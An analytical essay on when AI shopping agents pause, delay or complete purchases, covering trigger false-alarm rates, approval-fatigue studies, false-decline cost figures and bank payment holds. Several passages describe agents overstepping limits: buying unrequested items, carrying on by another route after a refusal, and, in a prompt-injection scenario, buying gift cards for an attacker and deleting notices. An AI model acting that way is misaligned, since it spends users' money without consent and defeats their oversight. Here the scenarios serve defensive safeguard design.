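An agent that runs all four triggers pauses a purchase when any of them fires. Suppose the example shopper's false-alarm rates are 10% for first-time merchants, 2% for unusual categories, 1% for unusual amounts and 3% for cart changes. The merchant and amount rates come from the shopper's own record, and the category rate is close to the Good–Turing estimate for new category codes. The cart-change rate is an assumption that a platform would have to check against its own carts.

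If the triggers fire independently, a wanted purchase avoids a pause only by passing all four:

0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.847

The triggers pause the other 15.3% of wanted purchases, about three a month or 37 a year. A fixed $100 limit alone would pause about 11% of wanted purchases, or 27 a year.

The triggers are not independent, but this changes the total very little. The share of wanted purchases that pause would be 10% if every other trigger fired only on purchases from new merchants, and 16% if no two triggers ever fired on the same purchase. A new category code nearly always comes with a new merchant, so the true share is probably closer to 13.6%, the figure if the category trigger causes no extra pauses.

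### Why almost every pause is a false alarm

Out of every 1,000 purchases by the shopper's agent, one is unwanted. If the triggers catch it, they also pause 15.3% of the 999 wanted purchases, so there are about 153 false alarms for each true one. This happens because wanted purchases are so much more common than unwanted ones, and the same base-rate effect makes fraud scores flag so many legitimate payments.

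The general formula is:

false alarms per unwanted purchase paused = f × (1 − p) / (r × p)

Here f is the false-alarm rate, r is recall and p is the share of purchases that are unwanted. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Wanted purchases paused | False alarms a month | False alarms per unwanted purchase paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 3.1 | 153 |
| The platform's own checks clear 80% of new merchants | 7.8% | 1.6 | 78 |
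| The agent buys from new merchants twice as often | 24.7% | 4.9 | 247 |
| The triggers catch only half of unwanted purchases | 15.3% | 3.1 | 306 |
| One purchase in 100 is unwanted | 15.3% | 3.0 | 15 |
| One purchase in 10,000 is unwanted | 15.3% | 3.1 | 1,530 |

Vetting merchants halves the number of false alarms, but the share of purchases that are unwanted has a far larger effect on how many false alarms the shopper sees for each useful pause. The triggers therefore look worse as the agent improves. If the agent's mistakes became ten times rarer, the shopper would still face three pauses a month but would wait about 40 years, on average, for one that caught an unwanted purchase.

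If one purchase in 1,000 is unwanted and the triggers catch every unwanted purchase, their combined false-alarm rate would have to be about 1% to bring the ratio down to ten false alarms for each true one. The unusual-amount trigger alone reaches that rate.

### How people answer repeated prompts

A pause prevents a loss only if the user notices the problem and says no. Coding agents provide the most data on this because they have asked users for approval millions of times. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

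Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. Even with perfect attention, the example shopper would approve 153 of every 154 pauses, or 99.4%.

Anthropic ran a test that gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

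The result is a poor guide to shopping for several reasons. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, whereas a shopper would be spending real money. A shell command is harder to read than "$340 for groceries". The drop from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, while the shopper would take 16 months to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic was also defending its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It did not report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in that test.

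Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment much closer to shopping, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and $12 of travel insurance. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, and about two-thirds of them refused each of the two purchases.

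Two-thirds probably overstates the rate in everyday use, because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. It may also understate the rate, since some participants who approved the insurance may have wanted it.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had picked out for review. These included all seven of the agent's excesses, but participants still approved 46% of the excesses. A third group set rules in advance for spending, messages, deletion and private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average and approved 67% of the excesses they were asked about. Yan warns against treating the comparison with the third group as cause and effect, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw.

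People's responses also depend on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes and 3% of its individual commands. A plan contains more to disagree with, so attention alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, the gap gives some support to asking once about a whole painting job instead of separately about the rollers and the ladder.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did some online tasks themselves and watched a recording of an agent doing others. When a shop slipped an extra item into the cart, 70% of those working alone and all of those supervising the agent avoided it, though each figure comes from only about ten people. Participants almost always checked the agent's work when it explicitly asked them to, for instance before placing an order.

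However, the supervisors looked only where the agent had looked. Several examined only the product the agent had chosen, and one accepted a trash bag and later realised that it might be too small. Supervisors avoided terms hidden in the small print only a third of the time. An approval prompt is therefore likely to catch a cart that doesn't match the request but miss a poor choice or a hidden subscription.

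*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned approvals off, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files. A payment prompt that shows only a shop's billing name has the same fault.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic says that by mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A shopper who bypasses purchase prompts in the same way misses the one useful prompt along with the 153 others.

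*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust in the agent. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route. A shopping agent could likewise offer the same unwanted filter from a second shop. The platform should apply a refusal to the purchase itself, not only to the shop selling it.

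In these studies, estimates of the chance that a user notices a bad purchase range from 5% to about two-thirds. A platform could measure this chance for its own users by occasionally asking them to approve a purchase they never requested, and cancelling it if they do.

### What false declines cost, and where the totals come from

Card issuers and merchants make the same kind of error when they decline a legitimate payment, and the industry often claims that these false declines cost many times more than fraud. Much of the repetition of this claim comes from two totals.

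The older figure is $118 billion a year in the United States, from Javelin's *False-Positive Card Declines Push Consumers to Abandon Issuers and Merchants* (2015), a press release based on a survey of 3,200 adults and the research firm's estimate of the market. Javelin called the sum an "annual decline amount", meaning the value of the payments that issuers wrongly refused. Javelin named no sponsor in the release. The 41-page report behind it, *Future Proofing Card Authorization* (2015), was for paying clients.

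The trade press reported the amount as sales that merchants had lost. Digital Transactions' *How False Rejections Cost More Than Actual Fraud* compared "$118 billion in lost sales for merchants" with $9 billion of card fraud. FF News repeated the comparison as a ratio, "more than 13 times", in an article about a Mastercard product for reducing false declines.

The two descriptions differ widely. $118 billion is about $3,600 in one year for each of the roughly 33 million people who had a payment wrongly declined. Few of them can have given up that much shopping, especially since more than half of the declines happened in stores, where the customer could use another card.

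The larger total, $443 billion in false declines against $6.4 billion of fraud, is a forecast for 2021 from the research firm Aite Group (2019). The firm based its report on an online study of 100 American merchants with annual revenue between $100 million and $1 billion. ClearSale, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, sponsored it. ClearSale's *New Data* presents the figure as a prediction, but *Payment optimization in the digital era*, a page from the American bank PNC, gives it as what false declines cost "each year".

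The research firm's later estimates are much smaller. Experian (2022) reports the firm's finding that merchants wrongly declined 1.16% of sales, which came to just over $11 billion of American online sales in 2021. By 2024 the firm was called Datos Insights, and Visa hosts its report *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends* on its website for merchants. In that report, Mattei and Inhofe (2024) estimate that wrongly declined sales came to $133 billion worldwide in 2022, less than a third of what the firm had forecast for 2021.

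| Estimate | False declines | Fraud | Ratio | How the total was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin, US, 2015 | $118 billion | $9 billion | 13 | Consumer survey and market estimate |
| Aite Group, forecast for 2021 | $443 billion | $6.4 billion | 69 | Forecast in a report on 100 US merchants |
| Mattei and Inhofe, worldwide, 2024 | $174 billion | $29 billion | 6 | 1.51% of all online sales |

The last row is the easiest to check. Mattei and Inhofe interviewed 200 merchants in the United States and Britain and found an average false-decline rate of 1.51%. Multiplying that by worldwide online sales of $11.55 trillion gives $174 billion. The calculation assumes the same rate applies in the rest of the world, and the sales figure includes trade between businesses.

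The methods merchants use to identify false declines also cast doubt on the word "lost". The most common one, which about a third of the merchants that track false declines use, is to look for customers who try again and succeed, so those customers completed their purchases. Another is to approve some suspicious orders on purpose and count the ones that nobody disputes, and those sales went through too.

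Some customers buy the same thing elsewhere after a false decline. Oxford Economics' *Black Boxes and Paradoxes* (2020), a report with the payment company Checkout.com, puts the cost of false declines to merchants at $20.3 billion in a year. Of that, $12.7 billion (63%) went to competitors and $7.6 billion was lost altogether.

Sales also can't be compared directly with fraud losses. A merchant that wrongly refuses a $100 order loses only its margin, but one that ships the order to a thief loses the goods. If 37% of the $174 billion had disappeared, as in the Oxford Economics split, and merchants earned a 30% margin, they would have lost about $20 billion, less than the $29 billion of fraud. The margin is invented and the split comes from a different sample, so this shows only how easily the comparison can reverse.

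Some vendors instead raise the total by adding lost future sales. The Fintech Times reports that Forter calculated a direct loss of $750,000 for every $500 million of transactions. Forter then assumed that each declined customer would have made nine more purchases within a year, which raised the loss to $6.75 million.

None of these totals comes from a central bank, an academic study or an issuer's own records. The rates of 1.16% and 1.51% are the most useful numbers because they don't depend on how much the world spends. The four triggers would interrupt the shopper's purchases at about ten times those rates.

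### Customers who stop using the card

The strongest evidence that false declines do lasting harm also comes from surveys. Javelin found that 39% of cardholders who had a payment wrongly declined said they abandoned the card, and another 25% used it less, according to Digital Transactions. After real fraud, a slightly higher share of cardholders, 45%, stop using the card.

These are self-reports, which a bank could test by tracking the customers whose purchases it had wrongly declined. Aite Group's *Combating False Declines Through Customer Engagement* (2017), a survey of 1,095 American consumers, found that people with higher incomes were more likely to leave their bank after a false decline. Richer shoppers also tend to use more shops, and a single cut-off for purchase amounts pauses them more often, so the users a platform interrupts most may be the ones most willing to leave.

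Part of the anger may come from not being told, since issuers did not contact 90% of the people they had wrongly declined. Of those affected, 53% called customer service. An agent that pauses always contacts the user, so 39% probably overestimates how many people would abandon an agent after a false alarm.

### A pause becomes a decline if nobody answers

After a false decline, the purchase fails unless someone tries again. PYMNTS points out that an agent may give up, go to another merchant or change the order without telling the user. The issuer and the merchant may then never learn that they turned away a good customer.

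After a false alarm, the purchase can go through only if the user answers in time. Link waits 30 minutes, and a UCP checkout session lasts six hours by default. If the user misses 5% of pauses, about two of the 37 wanted purchases paused each year will fail. Some of the 35 that go through will cost more, because a fare or sale price can change while the agent waits. If the triggers declined purchases instead of pausing them, all 37 would fail.

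The user can also refuse a purchase by mistake. In Yan's experiment, the participants who had to approve everything completed 94.1% of the actions their task required. If the shopper refused 5.9% of wanted purchases when asked, that would stop another two wanted purchases a year.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Whether to pause depends on the chance p that the purchase is unwanted, the chance q that the user notices and refuses it, the amount A the user would otherwise lose, and the cost c of an interruption.

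A pause costs c every time. It saves A only when the purchase is unwanted and the user notices, which happens with probability p × q. The average saving is therefore p × q × A, and the agent should pause when

p × q × A > c

Dividing both sides by p × q gives the smallest amount worth a question:

A > c / (p × q)

With q = 0.5 and c = $0.50, the limit is $1,000 when one purchase in 1,000 is unwanted and $100 when one in 100 is. Issuers weigh the same kinds of cost when they set cut-offs for their fraud scores.

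Part of c is the shopper's time. Yan's participants took 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each, which comes to 7 cents at $30 an hour. But they were already looking at the screen, while a shopper has to pick up a phone, remember the request and perhaps look up the shop. If that takes a minute, it costs 50 cents. Missed pauses add another 20 cents if 2% of pauses expire and each failed purchase costs the shopper $10 in trouble. Srivastava and Paul's estimate for a paid reviewer was about a dollar.

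The value of q matters just as much and is the least certain of the four. The table uses c = $0.50 and p = 0.01.

| Chance that the user notices | Source of the figure | Smallest amount worth a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | Yan's participants, on unrequested purchases | $75 |
| 50% | Assumption above | $100 |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers, early in a session | $294 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | $1,000 |

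A false alarm therefore does more than take up a minute of the user's time. If it makes the user less attentive, every later pause is less useful, and a purchase must be larger to justify pausing.

### A fixed limit assumes that every purchase is equally risky

If p is the same for every purchase, the rule becomes a fixed dollar limit. With the same q and c, Walmart's example limits of $50, $100 and $200 would be right for agents that make an unwanted purchase once in every 50, 100 and 200 orders, respectively. For an agent that makes one in every 1,000 orders, a $100 limit makes sense only if an interruption costs 5 cents.

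A trigger is useful because it changes p. Suppose 70% of unwanted purchases, but only 10% of wanted ones, come from new merchants, and we split the new-merchant purchases by whether the category is also new. The shares for unwanted purchases are invented.

| Purchase | Share of unwanted purchases | Share of wanted purchases | Chance that it is unwanted | Smallest amount worth a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
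| Familiar merchant | 30% | 90% | 0.03% | $3,000 |
| New merchant, familiar category | 40% | 8% | 0.5% | $200 |
| New merchant, new category | 30% | 2% | 1.5% | $68 |

In the second row, one of 1,000 purchases is unwanted and has a 40% chance of falling in the group. The group therefore contains 0.4 unwanted purchases on average. It also contains 8% of the 999 wanted purchases, or about 80. The chance that a purchase in the group is unwanted is 0.4 / 80.3, or 0.5%.

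With these three limits, the shopper would face about 1.5 false alarms a year instead of 37, if amounts are spread the same way in each group. The limits would let through about 93% of unwanted purchases, because most are too small to be worth asking about. The 7% they pause would account for about a quarter of the money in unwanted purchases. A single $1,000 limit would catch less than 1% of that money.

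A shopper who gets one unwanted purchase every four years, at an average of $49, loses about $12 a year. Running all four triggers on every purchase would cost about $18 a year in interruptions and save about $6 if the shopper noticed half of the bad purchases. The triggers would be worth running if about three purchases in 1,000 were unwanted, or if the average unwanted purchase cost more than about $150. A shopper whose agent buys gift cards or books travel could easily reach one of these thresholds.

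### What returns and refunds do to the amount at risk

The amount at risk is what the user would actually lose, which can be far from the price. If s is the chance of getting a refund, then

A = (1 − s) × price + s × cost of returning the goods

If a $120 lamp has a 90% chance of a refund and returning it costs $8 in postage and time, A is $12 + $7.20, or about $19. For a $120 gift card that someone has already spent, A is the full $120. At p = 0.01, where the limit is $100, the agent should pause for the gift card and buy the lamp without asking. The lamp would have to cost about $930 before pausing was worthwhile.

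The payment method also changes s, since a buyer can dispute a credit card charge but may have no way to recover a bank transfer. Because a successful dispute usually moves the loss to the merchant, a platform that counts only its users' losses will ask for confirmation less often than honest merchants would like.

The amount at risk can also exceed the purchase price. A traveller who misses a short connection may have to buy a second ticket. When deciding whether to pause before buying a $7 monthly membership, the software should use the annual cost of $84 rather than the first payment.

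## Can the purchase go ahead after a delay in which the user may cancel?

A right to cancel lowers the amount at risk much as a refund does, and it may take less of the user's attention than a pause. With a delay, the purchase goes through unless the user cancels in time, whereas a paused purchase goes through only if the user approves it.

In the earlier example, about two wanted purchases a year failed because the shopper missed the request to approve them. With a delay window, those purchases would go through, but so would an unwanted purchase if the shopper missed the platform's notice.

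Amazon's shopping assistant can buy an item automatically when the price falls to a level the customer has chosen, and the customer then has 24 hours to cancel, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Amazon runs the shop as well as the assistant, so it can hold the order itself. An agent that buys elsewhere depends on the merchant and the payment method for a similar delay.

### Cards, bank transfers and stablecoins

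A card payment has two steps, and a delay window fits between them. The issuer first authorises the payment, which reserves the money without moving it. The merchant later captures the payment, which collects the money. Before capture, the merchant can void the authorisation, and the issuer then releases the reserved amount. For a $60 order with a 24-hour window, the steps would be:

1. On Monday at 9 a.m. the agent places the order, and the issuer reserves $60.
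2. The platform notifies the shopper, who has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to cancel.
3. If the shopper cancels, the merchant voids the authorisation and no money leaves the account.
4. Otherwise the merchant captures the $60 and ships the goods.

Only the merchant can capture or void the authorisation, so this arrangement needs its cooperation. Many honest shops already capture only when they ship, but a fake shop would capture at once. The reserved $60 also counts against the card's limit during the window, and authorisations lapse, often after about a week.

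A platform can avoid relying on the merchant by waiting before it orders. For example, the wallet could withhold the one-time card number until the cancellation window closes. But the shop has not promised to hold the price or stock, so the software has to check the cart against the original choice again before paying.

Instant bank transfers have no gap between authorisation and collection. Zee News' *RBI contemplating one-hour lag in digital payments above Rs 10,000* reports that India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), warns that money sent this way is extremely difficult to recover. The payer's bank therefore has to hold the money until the cancellation period ends. The merchant has little reason to ship until it is paid.

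Stablecoins are digital tokens, usually worth a dollar each, that people send over a blockchain. The sender can't reverse a transfer once the network has confirmed it. To give the user time to cancel, a wallet can wait before sending the money, or it can pay into a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that releases the money to the seller at a deadline unless the user cancels first. The seller has to accept payment through the contract.

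A delay window after the order is impossible when settlement is immediate and final and the seller delivers at once. Nobody can cancel a gift card after the seller has emailed the code and someone has spent it. The agent can still wait before ordering, but this defeats the purpose of some purchases. An agent that buys data to finish a task can't wait a day for it.

### The British power to hold a transfer

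Since October 30, 2024, British payment firms have been allowed to hold a suspect bank transfer until the end of the fourth business day after the customer's order. A transfer ordered on a Thursday could wait until the following Wednesday. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the firms, explains the conditions in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). The firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and it must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after the order. It may use the time only to contact the payer or others, such as the police, and it must send the money as soon as it is satisfied.

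The FCA says that an unusual payment is "not necessarily suspicious" and justifies only further enquiry. A novelty or anomaly trigger alone would therefore not be enough for a British bank to hold a transfer. The FCA removed a list of risk factors from its draft, partly because firms feared the list would push them to delay any payment that matched an entry.

This power does not settle whether a payment should go ahead if the customer doesn't respond. Some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious after four days but had learned nothing more. The FCA replied that a delay does not change the terms on which a firm can refuse a payment, so the firm still has to choose between sending the money and refusing. The power excludes card payments that the merchant initiates, which make up most online shopping.

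### Cooling-off periods in Singapore and India

Singapore's largest bank, DBS, delays changes to an account rather than individual payments. Since March 7, 2026, customers have had to wait 12 hours before they can pay a new recipient, raise a transfer limit or change their contact details, according to CNA's *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for raising daily transfer limits*. DBS sends alerts during the wait, and transfers to existing payees within the current limits go through as usual. Delaying changes to contact details is sensible because a thief could otherwise redirect the alerts before emptying the account.

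The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) came closest to a true delay window when it proposed in April 2026 that banks hold account-to-account transfers above 10,000 rupees, a little over $100, for one hour. The bank would debit the account provisionally, and the transfer would go through unless the customer cancelled, which they could do for any reason, according to The Indian Express's *Why RBI proposes 1-hour delay for digital payments above Rs 10,000*. Transfers above the threshold made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost.

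The RBI argued that scammers create urgency and that an hour's wait breaks their psychological control over the victim. It also listed the objections that a compulsory delay conflicts with the purpose of instant payments, and that fraudsters might press victims to use the option of exempting a payee from the wait.

The one-hour delay would not have applied to payments to merchants. Kawale reports in *RBI proposes 1-hour delay for digital payments above ₹10,000 to curb fraud* that banks and payment companies usually check merchants before enabling payments to them, but that no comparable safeguard exists for transfers between accounts. Payments to a fake shop that passed those checks would therefore not have been delayed.

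The RBI's draft rules of November 23, 2026, leave out the one-hour delay proposed in April, Panda (2026) reports in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*. Under that proposal, a payment would have gone through after the hour if the customer did nothing. The draft keeps another April proposal, which lets a customer name a trusted person who must approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. The RBI first intended this for customers aged 70 and over, but the draft offers it to everyone as an option. If the trusted person does not answer within an hour, the bank declines the transfer, according to NDTV Profit's *RBI's New Anti-Fraud Plan*.

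### No count of the scams stopped

Neither the British Treasury nor the independent evaluation of Britain's scam policies reports how many holds stopped a scam or how many delayed a payment the customer wanted. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked the Treasury how often firms had used their power to hold payments in 2025 and how much fraud this had interrupted. The minister replied that the Treasury does not collect this data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Payments* (2026).

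The payment firms should have the figures, because the FCA expects them to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether they completed or refused it. But these records would give only a rough false-alarm rate, because a scam victim who insists on paying would count as a legitimate customer, and an honest payment that the firm refused would count as a prevented scam.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) covers a rule that makes payment firms reimburse scam victims, and lists the delay law as out of scope. It found that the value of scams in which victims made the transfer themselves was about 21% lower per month after October 2024 than in 2023. The reimbursement rule took effect on October 7, 2024, only 23 days before the power to delay, and applied to all firms at once, so these figures can't be used to separate the effect of the holds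 from that of the reimbursement rule.

The evaluation also found that stronger controls appeared to slow some payments, mainly riskier ones such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges and payments abroad. It found limited evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses, though its figures on abandoned payments came from one provider over one year.

British losses to purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive or don't exist, reached a record in 2025, according to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association. UK Finance counts claims when banks close them, so some of the losses date from before the delay power existed, and the figures don't show whether holds work.

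### What people say they want

YouGov and Michael Nevski, who directs global insights at Visa, surveyed 1,000 Americans, and 42% said they would be very or somewhat likely to let an AI make purchases for them. Of those roughly 420 people, 67% (28% of everyone surveyed) would use a safeguard that let a person review transactions above a set amount, and 81% would not be comfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorisation.

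Real-time spending notifications appealed to 65% of the men and 51% of the women in that group. A notification alone protects the user less than a delay window, because the money may already be gone when it arrives. YouGov also asked about a "panic button" that halts the agent, which 63% of the men and 59% of the women wanted.

Other surveys suggest that people prefer to approve purchases in advance. The logistics company Radial found that 53% of consumers would require approval before any purchase, while 39% would need to be able to review or cancel without penalty, according to Chain Store Age. Only 6% had shopped with an AI agent, so few respondents were answering from experience.

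The advertising company RTB House came closer to testing the value of cancellation in a survey of about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, Japan and France. Retail Dive reports that 42% of the American millennials surveyed would let an agent buy within a $250 budget if they could return the purchase within seven days, compared with about a third without that right. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that three-quarters of respondents were uncomfortable with an agent paying on its own, even within limits they had set.

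All these figures measure what people say they prefer, not what they do. Someone can ask to review every purchase above $100 and then tap "approve" without reading, as most of Anthropic's testers did when a dangerous command appeared. Visa, Radial and RTB House sell services to shops or payment companies, so they have an interest in how people shop. A platform could get better evidence by randomly giving half its users a pause and the other half a delay window, then counting cancellations, returns and complaints.

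### Who pays for the wait

A delay before ordering leaves the user exposed to price changes. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme describes a customer who asked his bank to transfer $500,000 so that he could buy gold. While the bank held the payment to check for fraud, a change in the exchange rate made the gold more expensive. The Ombudsman did not uphold his complaint about the delay, although the customer accepted the bank's offer of $1,500 for how it had explained the delay. Similarly, in Britain, a bank that holds a payment must cover interest and charges, but not the cost of a missed opportunity.

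If the agent orders first and the merchant waits to take payment, the merchant takes on the price risk. A shop that sets aside its last coat for 24 hours may turn away another buyer and then receive a cancellation. Free cancellation would also let an agent order the same coat from three shops and keep one. Merchants would probably respond by charging for cancellations or refusing agents' orders. Fresh food and same-day deliveries can't wait a day, so their cancellation period would have to end when the shop starts packing.

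An unexplained wait can also confuse the merchant and the agent. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation on its guidance warned that a merchant might think a delayed transfer had been cancelled and withhold the goods, only for the money to arrive days later. An agent could make the same mistake, buy the item elsewhere and leave the user with two. The platform should mark the order as waiting until the money has moved or been returned.

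The user may also never read the notice. Tunic Pay says two-thirds of people ignore their bank's scam warnings, based on an Opinium survey of 2,000 British adults, according to The Paypers. Tunic Pay sells scam-prevention software, so it benefits from that conclusion. Unread notices would weaken a delay window more than a pause, because the purchase goes through if the user doesn't read the notice.

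The length of the window determines how many notices the user sees in time. Suppose the example shopper sees half of all notices within two waking hours, half of the remainder in the next two, and so on. The shopper would see 71% of notices too late with a one-hour window, about 13% with a six-hour window, and under 2% with a 12-hour window.

Another purpose of bank holds is to outlast the pressure on a scam victim. In a survey of 15,110 American consumers for the payments company Block, nearly two-thirds of scam victims had paid within 24 hours, according to PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank*. The user of a shopping agent is usually under no such pressure and only needs time to check their phone.

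### A coat before midnight and gift cards at 1 a.m.

Suppose the example shopper asks for a winter coat for under $200. At 10:40 p.m. the agent finds one on sale for $180 at a shop that is new to the shopper but has passed the platform's checks. The shopper is asleep, and the price returns to $240 at midnight.

If the agent pauses to ask for approval, the request goes unanswered and the coat costs too much by morning. If the agent instead uses a delay window that runs until noon, it places the order and the issuer reserves $180. The shopper sees the notice at breakfast, does nothing, and saves $60. If the shopper doesn't want the coat, they can cancel with one tap, which releases the money. If they miss the notice, they can still return the coat for perhaps $8 in postage and time.

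Suppose text planted by an attacker leads the agent to buy $300 of gift cards from the usual supermarket at 1 a.m. The platform holds the order for six hours and then pays. The supermarket emails the codes at 7 a.m., the attacker spends them, and the shopper wakes at 7:30. Pausing the purchase until the shopper answered would have prevented the loss, because the shopper was asleep.

An attacker who can influence when the agent buys can choose a time when the user is least likely to reply. Counting only waking hours toward the cancellation window would help, but the user might be on a long flight or in hospital. The attacker could also have the agent place many small orders so that the user misses the important notice. The platform should send notices to the user's phone through a channel the agent can't read or change, because a hijacked agent with access to the user's email could delete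 notices sent there. The agent also shouldn't be able to shorten the window or exempt a seller, for the reason the RBI gave about pressured victims.

### A mixed rule

A platform can choose between paying immediately, delaying and pausing by comparing savings with interruption costs, as it does when deciding whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose one flagged purchase in 100 is unwanted. Answering a pause costs the shopper 50 cents of attention, and they stop half of the unwanted purchases. Glancing at a notice of a delayed purchase costs 10 cents, but they stop only a quarter. These figures are invented, and a platform would have to measure its own.

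A delay window is better than no check when the amount at risk, A, satisfies

0.01 × 0.25 × A > $0.10, so A > $40

A pause is better than a delay window when the additional purchases it stops are worth the additional attention:

0.01 × (0.50 − 0.25) × A > $0.50 − $0.10, so A > $160

If the purchase can't wait, the choice is between paying and pausing, and the limit is $100, as in the earlier calculation.

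| Amount at risk | Someone other than an unvetted seller can hold the order | Nobody can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $40 | Pay | Pay |
| $40 to $100 | Delay | Pay |
| $100 to $160 | Delay | Pause |
| Above $160 | Pause | Pause |

Under this rule, the refundable $120 lamp from the earlier example still goes through, and the $120 gift card still triggers a pause. An order for $95 headphones from an unfamiliar shop that refuses returns is delayed so the user can cancel, provided the wallet withholds the card number until the delay ends. Catching orders kept just under a limit still requires a rolling total.

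All three limits depend on how often flagged purchases are unwanted. If one in 1,000 were unwanted, the limits would be ten times as high, and almost every flagged purchase would go straight through. The $160 limit also leaves out pauses that expire before the user answers. Including the extra 20 cents estimated earlier for failed purchases would raise it to $240.

The platform should delay every change to the agent's permissions, because such a change involves no payment and a rule based on purchase amounts would never catch it. If the user, or someone using the user's account, raises a spending limit, marks a shop as trusted or changes the delivery address or the phone number for notices, the platform could apply DBS's 12-hour delay and send an alert to the old contact details.
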